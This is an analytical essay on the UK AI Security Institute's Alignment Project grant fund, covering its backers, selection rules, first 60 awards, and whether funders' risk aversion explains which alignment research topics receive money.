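The Alignment Project, a British fund launched in July 2025, gives outside funders more power, at least on paper, than Open Philanthropy had in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Open Philanthropy could read the proposals and reviews but had no say in the awards, whereas each funder in the Alignment Project may score applications by its own criteria. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies how to make it safe, runs the fund with money from governments, companies, philanthropies and venture capital firms. The first round funded 60 projects, including work in economic theory that would have had difficulty meeting NSF's requirement for tests on working systems.

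### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund began with £15 million. Besides AISI, its first backers included two British public funders (ARIA and UK Research and Innovation), the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which have a commercial interest in AI, also joined at the start.

In February 2026 another £12 million brought the project's total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new backers included OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government institute. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, contains no figure for any other backer, so readers cannot tell how much of the £27 million is public money.

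Even the original £15 million, about $20 million, was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. That estimate covers a narrow category, and Coefficient Giving's own broader total for 2024 is 14 times as large.

### How AISI chose the projects

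UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and a long set of answers to applicants, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, set out the procedure for the first round:

1. **Due diligence.** Applicants confirmed that they were eligible. AISI checked each organisation's legal registration and finances and looked for signs of fraud.
2. **Expression of interest.** Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work.
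3. **Shortlisting.** AISI's "research sponsors", the experts who would later advise the shortlisted teams, judged these short applications.
4. **Full proposal.** Each shortlisted team had four weeks to work with a sponsor on a full proposal and a detailed budget.
5. **Final decision.** A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals and made recommendations to a selection board. Individual funders could add their own scores.

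The sponsors used five criteria for shortlisting:

- **Relevance:** the project addresses the fund's research priorities.
- **Feasibility:** it has clear objectives and a realistic plan for meeting them on time and within budget.
- **Innovation:** it goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** it will produce tangible outputs that other people can use.
- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

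AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was about 7.5 percent overall, less than half the rate for new R01-type grants at NIH in 2015, and 59 percent for shortlisted applications.

About 94 percent of the rejections came at the first stage, when AISI's sponsors judged each proposal on little more than 1,200 words. At NSF, outside reviewers usually give their opinions before staff decide. In the Alignment Project, AISI's staff decided which proposals the final panel would see, so a speculative proposal needed a sponsor's support even if the panel was willing to take risks.

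AISI had scheduled one week for shortlisting. At half an hour each, 800 applications would take 400 hours to read, a full working week for ten people. AISI set that timetable before it knew how many people would apply, so shortlisting may have taken longer.

AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent four weeks improving a proposal will want it to succeed, but is also likely to understand an unusual idea better than anyone else at AISI. At Open Philanthropy in 2017, someone in that position would have argued for the grant. The rule only requires the panel to be independent of the sponsors, so other AISI staff could still sit on it.

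### Passing all five criteria

An application had to pass every criterion, so an excellent score on one could not make up for a failure on another. Suppose AISI marked each criterion out of 5 and required at least 3. (It published no marking scale.)

| | Relevance | Feasibility | Innovation | Actionability | Capacity | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative theory | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | Fails |
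| Routine experiment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | Passes |

A funder that averaged the marks would prefer the theory proposal. Under AISI's rule, doubts about feasibility are enough to rule it out, and speculative work attracts such doubts.

AISI may have applied the rule more loosely than this. After a webinar in August 2025, it told applicants that it would judge expressions of interest "holistically", but it added in the same answer that it expected proposals with clear relevance, feasibility and practical impact to do best, provided they were also sound and novel.

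AISI's requirements were still easier for theorists to meet than NSF's. AISI accepted research papers as deliverables and had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term benefits. The mathematician from the previous section could have promised a paper of definitions and theorems without a plan to test them on a system.

### What the funders could decide for themselves

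The guidance lets each coalition member "review and score applications according to their own criteria". AISI did not publish those criteria or explain how it would combine the scores, and the effect on risky proposals depends heavily on how it combined them.

Suppose five funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of liking a contested proposal. If any one of them can fund it alone, the proposal has a 67 percent chance of being funded. If all five have to like it, the chance is about 0.03 percent. The same clause could therefore work as a golden ticket, letting one funder approve a proposal alone, or give every funder a veto.

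Some details suggest that funders could back projects separately. UK AISI recommended different lengths for projects it funded directly and for Alignment Project projects in general. Only some funders would accept companies. The funding agreement is between the host organisation and "the funder(s)", which also fits with different members paying for different projects.

Even if one funder's support was enough, the guidance mentions funders' own scores only at the second stage, after AISI had cut the field to 101. A philanthropy therefore could not have used the clause to save a strange theory that AISI had rejected at the first stage.

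OpenAI said its contribution would not influence project selection and would only increase the number of vetted teams funded, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The increase was probably large. More than £27 million went to the first round, according to the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. That is about £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects.

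Extra money can help risky proposals even if the criteria stay the same, because a panel can fund proposals further down its list. However, the scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment made little use of a larger budget in this way.

### Who made the decisions

The public knows which organisations backed the fund and which projects won, but much less about who chose the projects. In its announcement, AISI credited "expert reviewers and a moderation board" without naming them, and did not say which funders supported each of the three awards it described. Applicants who failed at the first stage received no individual feedback, unlike those at NSF. An outsider could request more under freedom of information law, since AISI is part of a government department and the exemption Parliament gave ARIA does not cover it.

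AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. It did not tell applicants what would count as a conflict, or whether a company's employees could score work on that company's products. OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined the coalition before applications opened.

A company could mark down a study that might embarrass it, or favour a method that it hoped to use. This could happen without bad faith, because its researchers may sincerely think their own approach is the most promising. There is no evidence that any company influenced an award in this way, but outsiders could not easily find out if one had.

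Companies might also benefit from the results. Grant recipients own the intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AISI did not say whether coalition members would receive such licences. Publication rules could also vary by funder. AISI advised applicants to clarify any requirements before releasing their results, though a researcher looking for flaws in a company's model would want to do so before accepting that company's money.

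The fund also has seven expert advisers. The UK government's press release describes the project as "led by" them, but UK AISI says only that they guide the project's direction and research focus. Neither description mentions a vote on individual awards. Two of the advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment, which suggests that theoretical research had influential supporters.

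Another adviser is Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 awards. Nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision to fund it. AISI could have removed any doubt by explaining in its announcement how it had handled LawZero's application.

### Milestones and payment in arrears

AISI pays successful applicants monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. It may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. Its Challenge Fund, which offers smaller grants for AI security research, has the same payment terms and also uses research sponsors, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. So these practices seem to be AISI's usual way of managing grants, rather than something the private funders requested.

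An average award of £450,000, spread over 18 months, would pay for £25,000 of work a month. If payment arrived a month after each bill, the host organisation would need £50,000 in cash to keep the project going. If a late milestone delayed payment by another two months, the host would need £100,000.

Milestones, like the benchmarks in the 2025 executive order, are harder to set for theory than for experiments. A sensible sponsor might agree to a milestone such as "report on two candidate definitions", which a mathematician could meet even if both definitions failed.

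The funders may stop paying, or ask for a partial refund, if a team cannot complete its project and has no valid reason. AISI gave applicants no examples of valid reasons. If a disproved hypothesis counts as one, the rule mainly protects against teams that abandon their work, but otherwise researchers would be taking a financial risk whenever they proposed something that might be impossible. ARIA's theory programme was clearer on this point, since Dalrymple expected researchers to drop some of their starting hypotheses.

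The staff also check whether the final report shows that the project achieved all its agreed outcomes. This check and the payment rules give applicants a reason to promise modest results, even when their research question is bold.

Short grants may have been a greater obstacle to slow theoretical work. The first set of answers, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recommended projects of four to six months, with longer ones considered case by case. AISI soon changed the recommendation to between 6 and 24 months for the fund in general, but kept four to six months for projects it funded directly. It gave no reason for the difference, though government departments' annual budgets may explain it.

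AISI also warned career changers that their applications were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field, and it would not pay for training.

### Where AISI relaxed the usual rules

The fund was unusually open to small groups. Teams of one or two people could apply, and AISI might match an independent researcher with an organisation that would receive and manage the grant. The lead applicant still needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could take part only as collaborators.

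It also covered all eligible costs, including the share of rent, administration and computing systems that supported the project. The eight-person American group in the earlier budget example recovered only 60 percent of its overhead from NSF.

Companies could also apply, though the money might come as venture capital in exchange for part ownership. Under UK subsidy rules, an applicant that sold goods or services in a market counted as an "enterprise" and could be ineligible for some grants if it had already received more than £315,000 in small subsidies over three financial years.

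The greatest departure from ordinary merit review was that sponsors advised applicants on scope, methods, risks and budgets before the final panel saw their proposals. UK AISI reports that shortlisted teams sharpened their plans and their "theory of change", their account of how the research would eventually make AI safer. Many academics would need such help. An economist, for example, may know how to prove a theorem about incentives without knowing which alignment problems it could solve.

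Such help should reduce the penalty for proposals that look risky only because the applicants are new to the field. It does less for inherently uncertain ideas, and a cautious sponsor might persuade an applicant to replace a strange question with a familiar one. AISI could measure the effect by asking independent experts to rate the short applications and the full proposals for both quality and risk.

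### The first 60 projects

UK AISI was much more welcoming of theoretical work than Open Philanthropy had been a few months earlier. Its *Our priority research areas* organises the agenda by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The agenda covers both AI control and the design of systems that do not attempt dangerous actions.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". Some theorists whom Open Philanthropy's 2025 call discouraged may have found AISI a better fit, provided they could meet the feasibility criterion.

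Applications came from 42 countries, and the 60 winning projects are in eight. They include work in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory (the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data). When AISI announced the awards, it described three projects in detail but did not give the number of projects in each field.

| Project | What the researchers plan to do | What is still speculative |
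|---|---|---|
| LawZero's "Scientist AI" | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and which tracks how trustworthy its sources are | Whether an AI trained to have few goals of its own would remain both safe and useful as it became more capable |
| Mechanism and information design, led by Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users, and how people could shape that behaviour by choosing what it remembers | Whether real AI systems respond to incentives and information as the models assume |
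| Precision optimisation, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution | Whether more predictable training would let developers steer a system towards aligned behaviour |

The economics project is the closest of the three to pure theory. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good result, as in a well-designed auction. Bergemann and Morris want to apply it to AI systems, which differ from people because their designers can make them forget. For example, an AI that forgot every safety test could not use past tests to recognise the next one.

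Economists have agreed standards for judging such models, so a panel could assess the mathematics with some confidence, but the application to AI is speculative. MIRI's reviewers faced a different problem in 2016, when experts disagreed about whether the mathematical questions themselves were worth asking.

The Stanford project starts from an existing algorithm called Energy Conserving Descent. With current methods, developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions a neural network will learn. If the algorithm makes some solutions more likely in a known way, researchers might be able to favour an aligned solution over a simpler but misaligned one. They plan to test the algorithm at a meaningful scale, so they could learn fairly soon whether the first part of the idea works.

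They will also examine whether one technical change speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would value such a change even if it did nothing for safety. NSF would have had to decide whether the project broke its rule against proposals improving safety mainly through better performance.

LawZero's approach departs furthest from how companies now build AI, since most companies are developing agents that act on a user's behalf. Researchers can still test its individual parts, for example by measuring whether the system separates fact from opinion or whether its checker catches false hypotheses. Success on those tests would not show that the whole design would be safe in a much more capable system.

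Experts could reasonably disagree about all three projects' chances of success, but each has established researchers or a prominent founder behind it and produces something a reviewer can check along the way. AISI chose them to illustrate the range of its awards, so they may not be typical of the other 57. They show that public-sector criteria allow theoretical work when applicants can describe their next steps clearly.

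### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer. By August, according to the fund's website, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", which left researchers who had revised rejected proposals for the summer with no second round to enter. AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason on the website. Money is one possible explanation, since the first round had used more than £27 million and another would probably have needed new contributions. The fund had also lost some of the people who ran it. In June, members of AISI's alignment team left to start Resolution, then called Sequent. They included Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Irving writes in *Reflections on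 AISI* that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons.

Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times what the Alignment Project divided among 60 teams. AISI had a published procedure and about sixteen backers, but it relied on a few specialists to write the research agenda, judge the first applications and advise the winners. Some projects may run for two years, so their teams could need new sponsors before the projects end.

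## Does risk aversion explain which alignment topics are funded?

Through the Alignment Project, a government institute paid economists to do alignment theory. This counts against the view that answering to taxpayers keeps funders away from speculative research. Donna Ginther, the economist who studied NIH's fellowships, gave the usual view in *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news report in *Nature*. She said public funders have "a much lower tolerance for failure", so they review proposals more conservatively.

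To test whether risk aversion explains which alignment topics are funded, researchers need predictions that could turn out false. They have none if they count every unfunded idea as evidence of caution and every funded one as an exception.

### Two predictions and nine cases

If risk aversion caused by review and accountability is the main reason funders choose some alignment topics over others, public funders, who answer to more people, should support speculative work less than philanthropies do. Funders whose staff have more discretion should also support speculative work more, whether their money is public or philanthropic.

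The table compares both predictions with the nine cases. "Agreement" means only that a case turned out as predicted. Something other than risk aversion may have produced the result.

| Case | Public funders back less speculative work | Funders with more discretion back more |
|---|---|---|
| NIH review panels | Missing data: no alignment grants to compare | Missing data: nobody measured how risky the staff's choices of fellows were |
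| Political attacks on US grants | Missing data: no count of speculative proposals before and after an attack | Missing data |
| NSF exploratory awards and ARIA | Conflict: ARIA funded speculative theory | Mixed: ARIA's director used his discretion, but NSF's officers left most of theirs unused |
| Federal compliance costs | Missing data: nobody knows which groups stayed away | Missing data |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI | Agreement: a philanthropy backed theory that most reviewers doubted | Agreement: staff could overrule the reviewers |
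| Open Philanthropy's calls of 2021 and 2025 | Conflict: a philanthropy steered applicants towards experiments | Conflict: staff had wide discretion and still preferred testable work |
| Good Ventures' withdrawals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Missing data: the known withdrawals were not from alignment theory | Weak agreement: one group of recommenders backed a theory nonprofit that another group passed over |
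| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Agreement: NSF mostly funded work on robots and vehicles | Missing data: all proposals went through the same review |
| UK Alignment Project | Conflict: a government institute asked for theory and funded it | Mixed: applicants had to pass five criteria, but a few staff made most of the rejections |

The first prediction fits two cases and conflicts with three. Two of the conflicts are especially damaging to it because of their timing. In early 2025, a philanthropy that doesn't answer to voters advised applicants to avoid its most speculative topics if they could. A few months later, a government institute published an agenda that a forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called "surprisingly theoretical".

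ARIA and AISI are arguably unusual public bodies, since Parliament created ARIA to take risks and alignment researchers helped to run AISI's fund. The prediction might still hold for ordinary agencies that rely on merit review. But the only real test of that is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and NSF's call for proposals ruled out most pure theory before any panel met.

The second prediction fits the cases slightly better, though discretion seems mainly to let people fund what they already believe in. That was mathematical guarantees at ARIA and deep learning at Open Philanthropy in 2021. Nine cases are too few to show how often either prediction holds, especially since four of them lack the data to test it.

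### Who applies and who wins

A funder's awards depend on both which proposals it receives and how reviewers treat them. The table below shows a hypothetical funder that receives 1,000 applications and funds 20 percent of the ordinary ones.

| Situation | Speculative applications | Their success rate | Speculative awards | All awards | Speculative share of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, many applicants | 100 | 20% | 20 | 200 | 10% |
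| Penalty in review | 100 | 10% | 10 | 190 | 5.3% |
| Few applicants | 10 | 20% | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Few applicants and a penalty | 10 | 10% | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |

If speculative proposals would otherwise receive 10 percent of awards, reviewers who halve their success rate cut that share to about 5 percent. If a shortage of applicants leaves speculative proposals at only 1 percent of applications, they receive about 1 percent of awards even when reviewers are fair. To cut the share to 1 percent without a shortage, reviewers would have to fund only 1.8 percent of speculative proposals, an eleventh of the rate for other proposals.

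If speculative proposals make up a fraction *p* of applications and succeed *r* times as often as the rest, their share of awards is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). The riskiest NIH grants were about a fifth less likely to win renewal than the safest. If speculative proposals face the same penalty, *r* is about 0.8, and proposals that make up 10 percent of applications would win about 8.2 percent of awards. A penalty of that size could not explain why a topic had almost disappeared from a funder's awards.

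However, penalties can compound over several stages. If reviewers cut the relative chances of speculative proposals by a quarter at each of two stages, *r* falls to 0.56. The first stage may be harsher. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) reports that the European Research Council's penalty on applicants with a record of novel work arose mainly when panel members screened short summaries. AISI also made most of its rejections based on short applications.

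The calculation treats the number of applicants as fixed, but researchers can guess how reviewers will react before deciding whether to apply. Suppose a theorist needs 120 hours to write a proposal and values an award at 800 hours of work. With a 20 percent chance of success, applying is worth 160 hours on average, so the theorist applies. With a 10 percent chance, it is worth only 80 hours, so the theorist does not. A penalty that looks modest in the review data could therefore deter most applicants. Those who still applied might have unusually strong proposals and succeed as often as everyone else, so equal success rates would not prove that the funder was indifferent to risk.

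### Do researchers censor themselves?

The most quoted evidence comes from Fast Grants, a philanthropic scheme that funded COVID-19 research in 2020. Its founders were the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. They surveyed their grant recipients and published the results in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of the respondents, 78 percent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Most also said their research would become more ambitious (81 percent) and that they would work outside their usual field (62 percent), while 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

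The last figure comes closest to measuring suppressed speculative work, and it is much lower than the first. It represents only about 36 people, because 81 recipients answered from a scheme that had made more than 260 grants. Those who replied may have been the ones most frustrated with ordinary funding. *Nature* describes the imagined funding as permanent as well as unconstrained, so some respondents may have been thinking about job security. The survey also cannot distinguish respondents who feared reviewers' dislike of risk from those who simply had to stick to the plans an agency had approved.

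In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham offered a nationally representative sample of US professors a hypothetical grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent changed the chance that a professor would choose a given research strategy by only one or two percentage points.

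The two surveys are compatible, because Myers and Tham told all their respondents that the money could go to any project. They measured how more time or money affects scientists who are already free to choose their projects, while the Fast Grants question was about gaining that freedom. For alignment theory, their results suggest that a five-year grant might lead a tenured mathematician to take more risks but have little effect on a newcomer without a secure job. Larger grants also made professors more likely to expand their current projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try unrelated work. A funder that wants new directions may therefore do better with many small grants than with a few large ones.

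Scientists have reasons for caution that funders do not control. Franzoni and colleagues describe a study of chemistry papers in which those exploring entirely new relationships received 52 percent more citations on average than those repeating known ones. Research of this kind was also more likely to fail, and the extra citations may not have compensated for that risk. A young scientist who needs publications to keep a job could sensibly choose the safer work even if reviewers favored risky proposals.

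Joanna Kempner's survey of scientists whose grants had come under political attack is still the clearest evidence that some scientists drop topics. None of these surveys covers alignment researchers. Researchers could survey that field by asking each person for their best idea and the last idea they submitted for funding, then having outside experts rate how speculative each one was.

### What the rival explanations predict

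An agency's mission can determine which topics it funds, whatever its attitude to risk. Besides the Alignment Project, AISI ran a programme to protect infrastructure and services, such as financial markets and healthcare, from AI-related risks. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications. The success rate was similar to the Alignment Project's (under 7 percent, compared with about 7.5 percent), but the subjects were very different. If mission matters most, topics should change when an agency starts a programme with a new purpose, even under the same ministers. A risk-averse agency would choose the safer projects within each programme, but the lists of winners cannot show whether AISI did.

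If eligibility rules explain the funding gap, funding should differ by organisation rather than by idea. A theorist at Yale should do as well as an experimenter at Yale, and both should do better than an independent researcher. The gap should also shrink when a funder relaxes its rules, as AISI did by helping independent researchers find a host organisation. If risk aversion explains the gap, the Yale theorist should still do worse than the Yale experimenter.

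If the wording of a call affects which topics are funded, the effect should appear before review begins. Theory proposals would not be submitted, or staff would return them unread, and many more would arrive when the same funder issued a broader call. The four required sections in NSF's safety call and the warnings in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call both fit this explanation. But a risk-averse funder could also write a narrow call to avoid considering risky proposals. Drafts and internal emails could show whether staff chose the wording to avoid failures or for some other reason. Open Philanthropy said it had chosen areas its evaluators knew for the 2025 call.

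Staff expertise may explain which topics are funded. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) writes that when Coefficient Giving neglects a promising area, the likely reason is that staff have no time to think about it or cannot tell good proposals from bad. If expertise is the constraint, funding for a topic should rise soon after someone who understands it joins the staff, even if the donor and the approval rules stay the same. This seems to have happened when Jake Mendel, who had worked mostly on mathematical theory, became a grantmaker there. A colleague commented on the post that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and interpretability.

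Both were recruiting at the time and had reason to stress how much one new employee could achieve. Still, the details are plausible, because the team had only three grant investigators for more than $140 million of grants that year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another Coefficient Giving recruitment post, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. With so few people, one person's background can noticeably change which topics get money. A critic who had spoken to the funder's staff argued similarly in the comments that Coefficient Giving could fund the work that theorists favour, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to see why it might help.

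If a donor's preferences determine which topics are funded, the topics should change when the donor's mind does, even if the staff and the science stay the same. Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 and partial return in 2025 fit this pattern. Fear of embarrassment can lead to the same refusal as a lack of interest, but a donor who fears criticism might still fund the topic anonymously, while an uninterested one will not fund it at all. Several individuals gave Fast Grants at least a million dollars without ever speaking to its founders, but relatively few organisations contributed. The founders suspected that the project seemed too odd for other organisations.

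If speculative topics get little funding because few researchers work on them, funders should receive few speculative applications but approve them about as often as others. Coefficient Giving believes that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. But the number of applications partly depends on the funder, and one that receives few theory proposals may not have looked very hard for them. Mendel describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power. After several conversations about more ambitious plans, he and a collaborator received $1 million and later founded a company that helps to prove software correct. Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 in a week, partly because of the pandemic and a form that took under half an hour.

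Funders may also be right that much speculative work is unpromising. If so, experts with no grant to defend should be as doubtful as the funder's staff. Most of the people who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 were roughly such experts, since they wrote anonymously and did not decide the grant, and they were mostly unimpressed. This is evidence that funders' doubts reflect honest judgement rather than fear of blame, though Soares would answer that the reviewers misunderstood the work's purpose.

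The career of the biochemist Katalin Karikó shows how difficult it can be to tell risk aversion from sound scientific judgment. According to Franzoni and colleagues, Karikó submitted more than 20 grant applications for research on messenger RNA, the basis of two COVID-19 vaccines, and was repeatedly rejected. Reviewers of a later application wanted more preliminary data and doubted that some of the experiments would work. At first, reviewers could have objected on sound scientific grounds, because the body's immune response still prevented the method from working. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman published a solution in 2005, but they still struggled to get funding. The later rejections are harder to justify, though the reviewers were also judging particular plans for treating strokes. We also can't tell from one famous success how often such reviewers were right.

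If funders judge topics honestly, funding should also follow the evidence. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. By then, theory had become much easier to do and check. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how a Resolution researcher and a team of AI agents took about a week to produce a computer-checked version of a major result in geometry, at an estimated cost of $135,000. At that price, even a funder that had never been averse to risk would have good reason to fund more theory. But Coefficient Giving had also cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, so the grant fits the risk-aversion hypothesis too, since the extra discretion could explain it.

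Staff expertise and the wording of calls for proposals currently explain more about which alignment topics the philanthropies fund than fear of failure does. They account for both the neglect of theory in 2021 and the later interest in it, and the funder gave them as reasons. There is less evidence about government agencies, because nobody outside NSF has seen the proposals it rejected.

### Could public money make alignment research worse?

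Some alignment researchers worry instead that a very large public programme would fund too much weak work, and a few would rather have no public money at all.

Their argument starts from the claim that average researchers, rather than the best ones, set a field's standards. If a government suddenly offered billions for alignment, many people would relabel their existing work as alignment. They would soon outnumber the original researchers, train the newcomers and sit on the review panels. Politicians who knew nothing about the subject would defer to them as experts. Good researchers would struggle to find one another and would have to disguise their work to suit the panels. Cancer research can survive a good deal of waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no equivalent test for systems that do not yet exist.

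An example shows how this could happen even if the extra money produced some good research. Suppose 30 of a field's 100 researchers understand the central problem, and new funding attracts 900 more, of whom 45 understand it. The number who understand rises from 30 to 75, but their share falls from 30 percent to 7.5 percent. If a funder picks three reviewers at random, the chance that at least two of them understand the problem falls from about 22 percent to less than 2 percent.

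Defenders of public funding reply that the danger comes from expanding a difficult field too fast, which private money could also do. Universities already support specialised research that politicians don't understand. France has many secure, publicly funded posts in mathematics and has won far more Fields medals than its size would suggest. Machine learning is a huge field that receives a good deal of public money, and it has progressed rapidly. Private grantmakers can also judge poorly, and some decide largely on reputation and other superficial signs.

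The comparison with mathematics is only partly reassuring, since a correct proof may be irrelevant to real AI. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for alignment theory. It is weaker for experiments with quick results, because machine learning researchers can see whether a program works.

The critics' worry also assumes that the funder chooses reviewers more or less at random, which a competent funder would not do. AISI used specialists to write its agenda and turned most applicants down. That is modest evidence that a public body can be selective with a budget of £27 million, though a programme a thousand times larger would need far more specialists than the field has. The worry is also in some tension with the risk-aversion hypothesis. An agency could both reject strange ideas and approve familiar but useless ones, but more tolerance for risk would correct only the first mistake.

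### Data that would separate the explanations

Rejected applications would be the most useful data. Outside experts who did not know the outcomes could read the full text of each proposal and rate its quality and how speculative it was. An investigator could then find the stage at which speculative proposals disappear. If none are submitted, the cause must be supply, self-censorship or the wording of the call. If staff return them without review, the cause is eligibility or formal requirements. Only a gap between speculative and other proposals of equal quality that appears after expert review would point to a risk penalty.

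If review forms asked separately about a project's importance and its chance of success, funders could use individual reviewers' scores to distinguish caution from real doubt that a project would succeed. A reviewer whose own scores favour the riskier project but who recommends the safer one is probably trying to avoid risk or blame. Funders should also record every case in which staff overruled the reviewers, and the reason.

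No alignment funder has enough applications to test on its own whether speculative proposals succeed less often. Suppose they succeed 4 percent of the time and others succeed 8 percent of the time, which is about the average rate at AISI. An investigator would need about 550 proposals of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level. AISI received just over 800 in total, and most of them were probably not speculative. Several funders would have to pool their records, or use reviewers' scores, which carry more information than a yes-or-no funding decision.

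Experiments could also test the causes directly. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, proposed four for NIH:

- Tell a random group of grantees that their renewal applications should contain no preliminary data.
- Extend a random group's grants by one to five years.
- Have some panels use quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for a proposal costs *n*² credits.
- Excuse a random group from annual progress reports and encourage them to follow the research wherever it leads.

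Quadratic voting would let reviewers show how strongly they support each proposal. With 100 credits, a reviewer could give one proposal ten votes or four proposals five votes each, so an enthusiast could strongly support a contested idea but would have much less influence over the others. If the panels using it chose riskier work, the usual way of combining scores would be partly responsible for the caution. Excusing grantees from reports would test the effect of accountability more directly. Myers and Tham's results suggest that the longer grants would mostly affect scientists with tenure.

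Azoulay expects the agency's own appetite for risk to be the biggest obstacle to such trials. A small alignment funder could run some of them more easily. For example, Coefficient Giving could send half of the theorists it knows its usual invitation, send the other half the same invitation without the warning about a high bar, and compare what they submit.

Even good records would miss some speculative research. Weissman paid for part of the early messenger RNA work from an existing NIH grant for a different subject, so a count of awards by title would have missed it. Alignment theorists at universities may do the same with grants for ordinary mathematics or computer science. To measure how much speculative work public money supports, an investigator would have to ask researchers how they used their grants.
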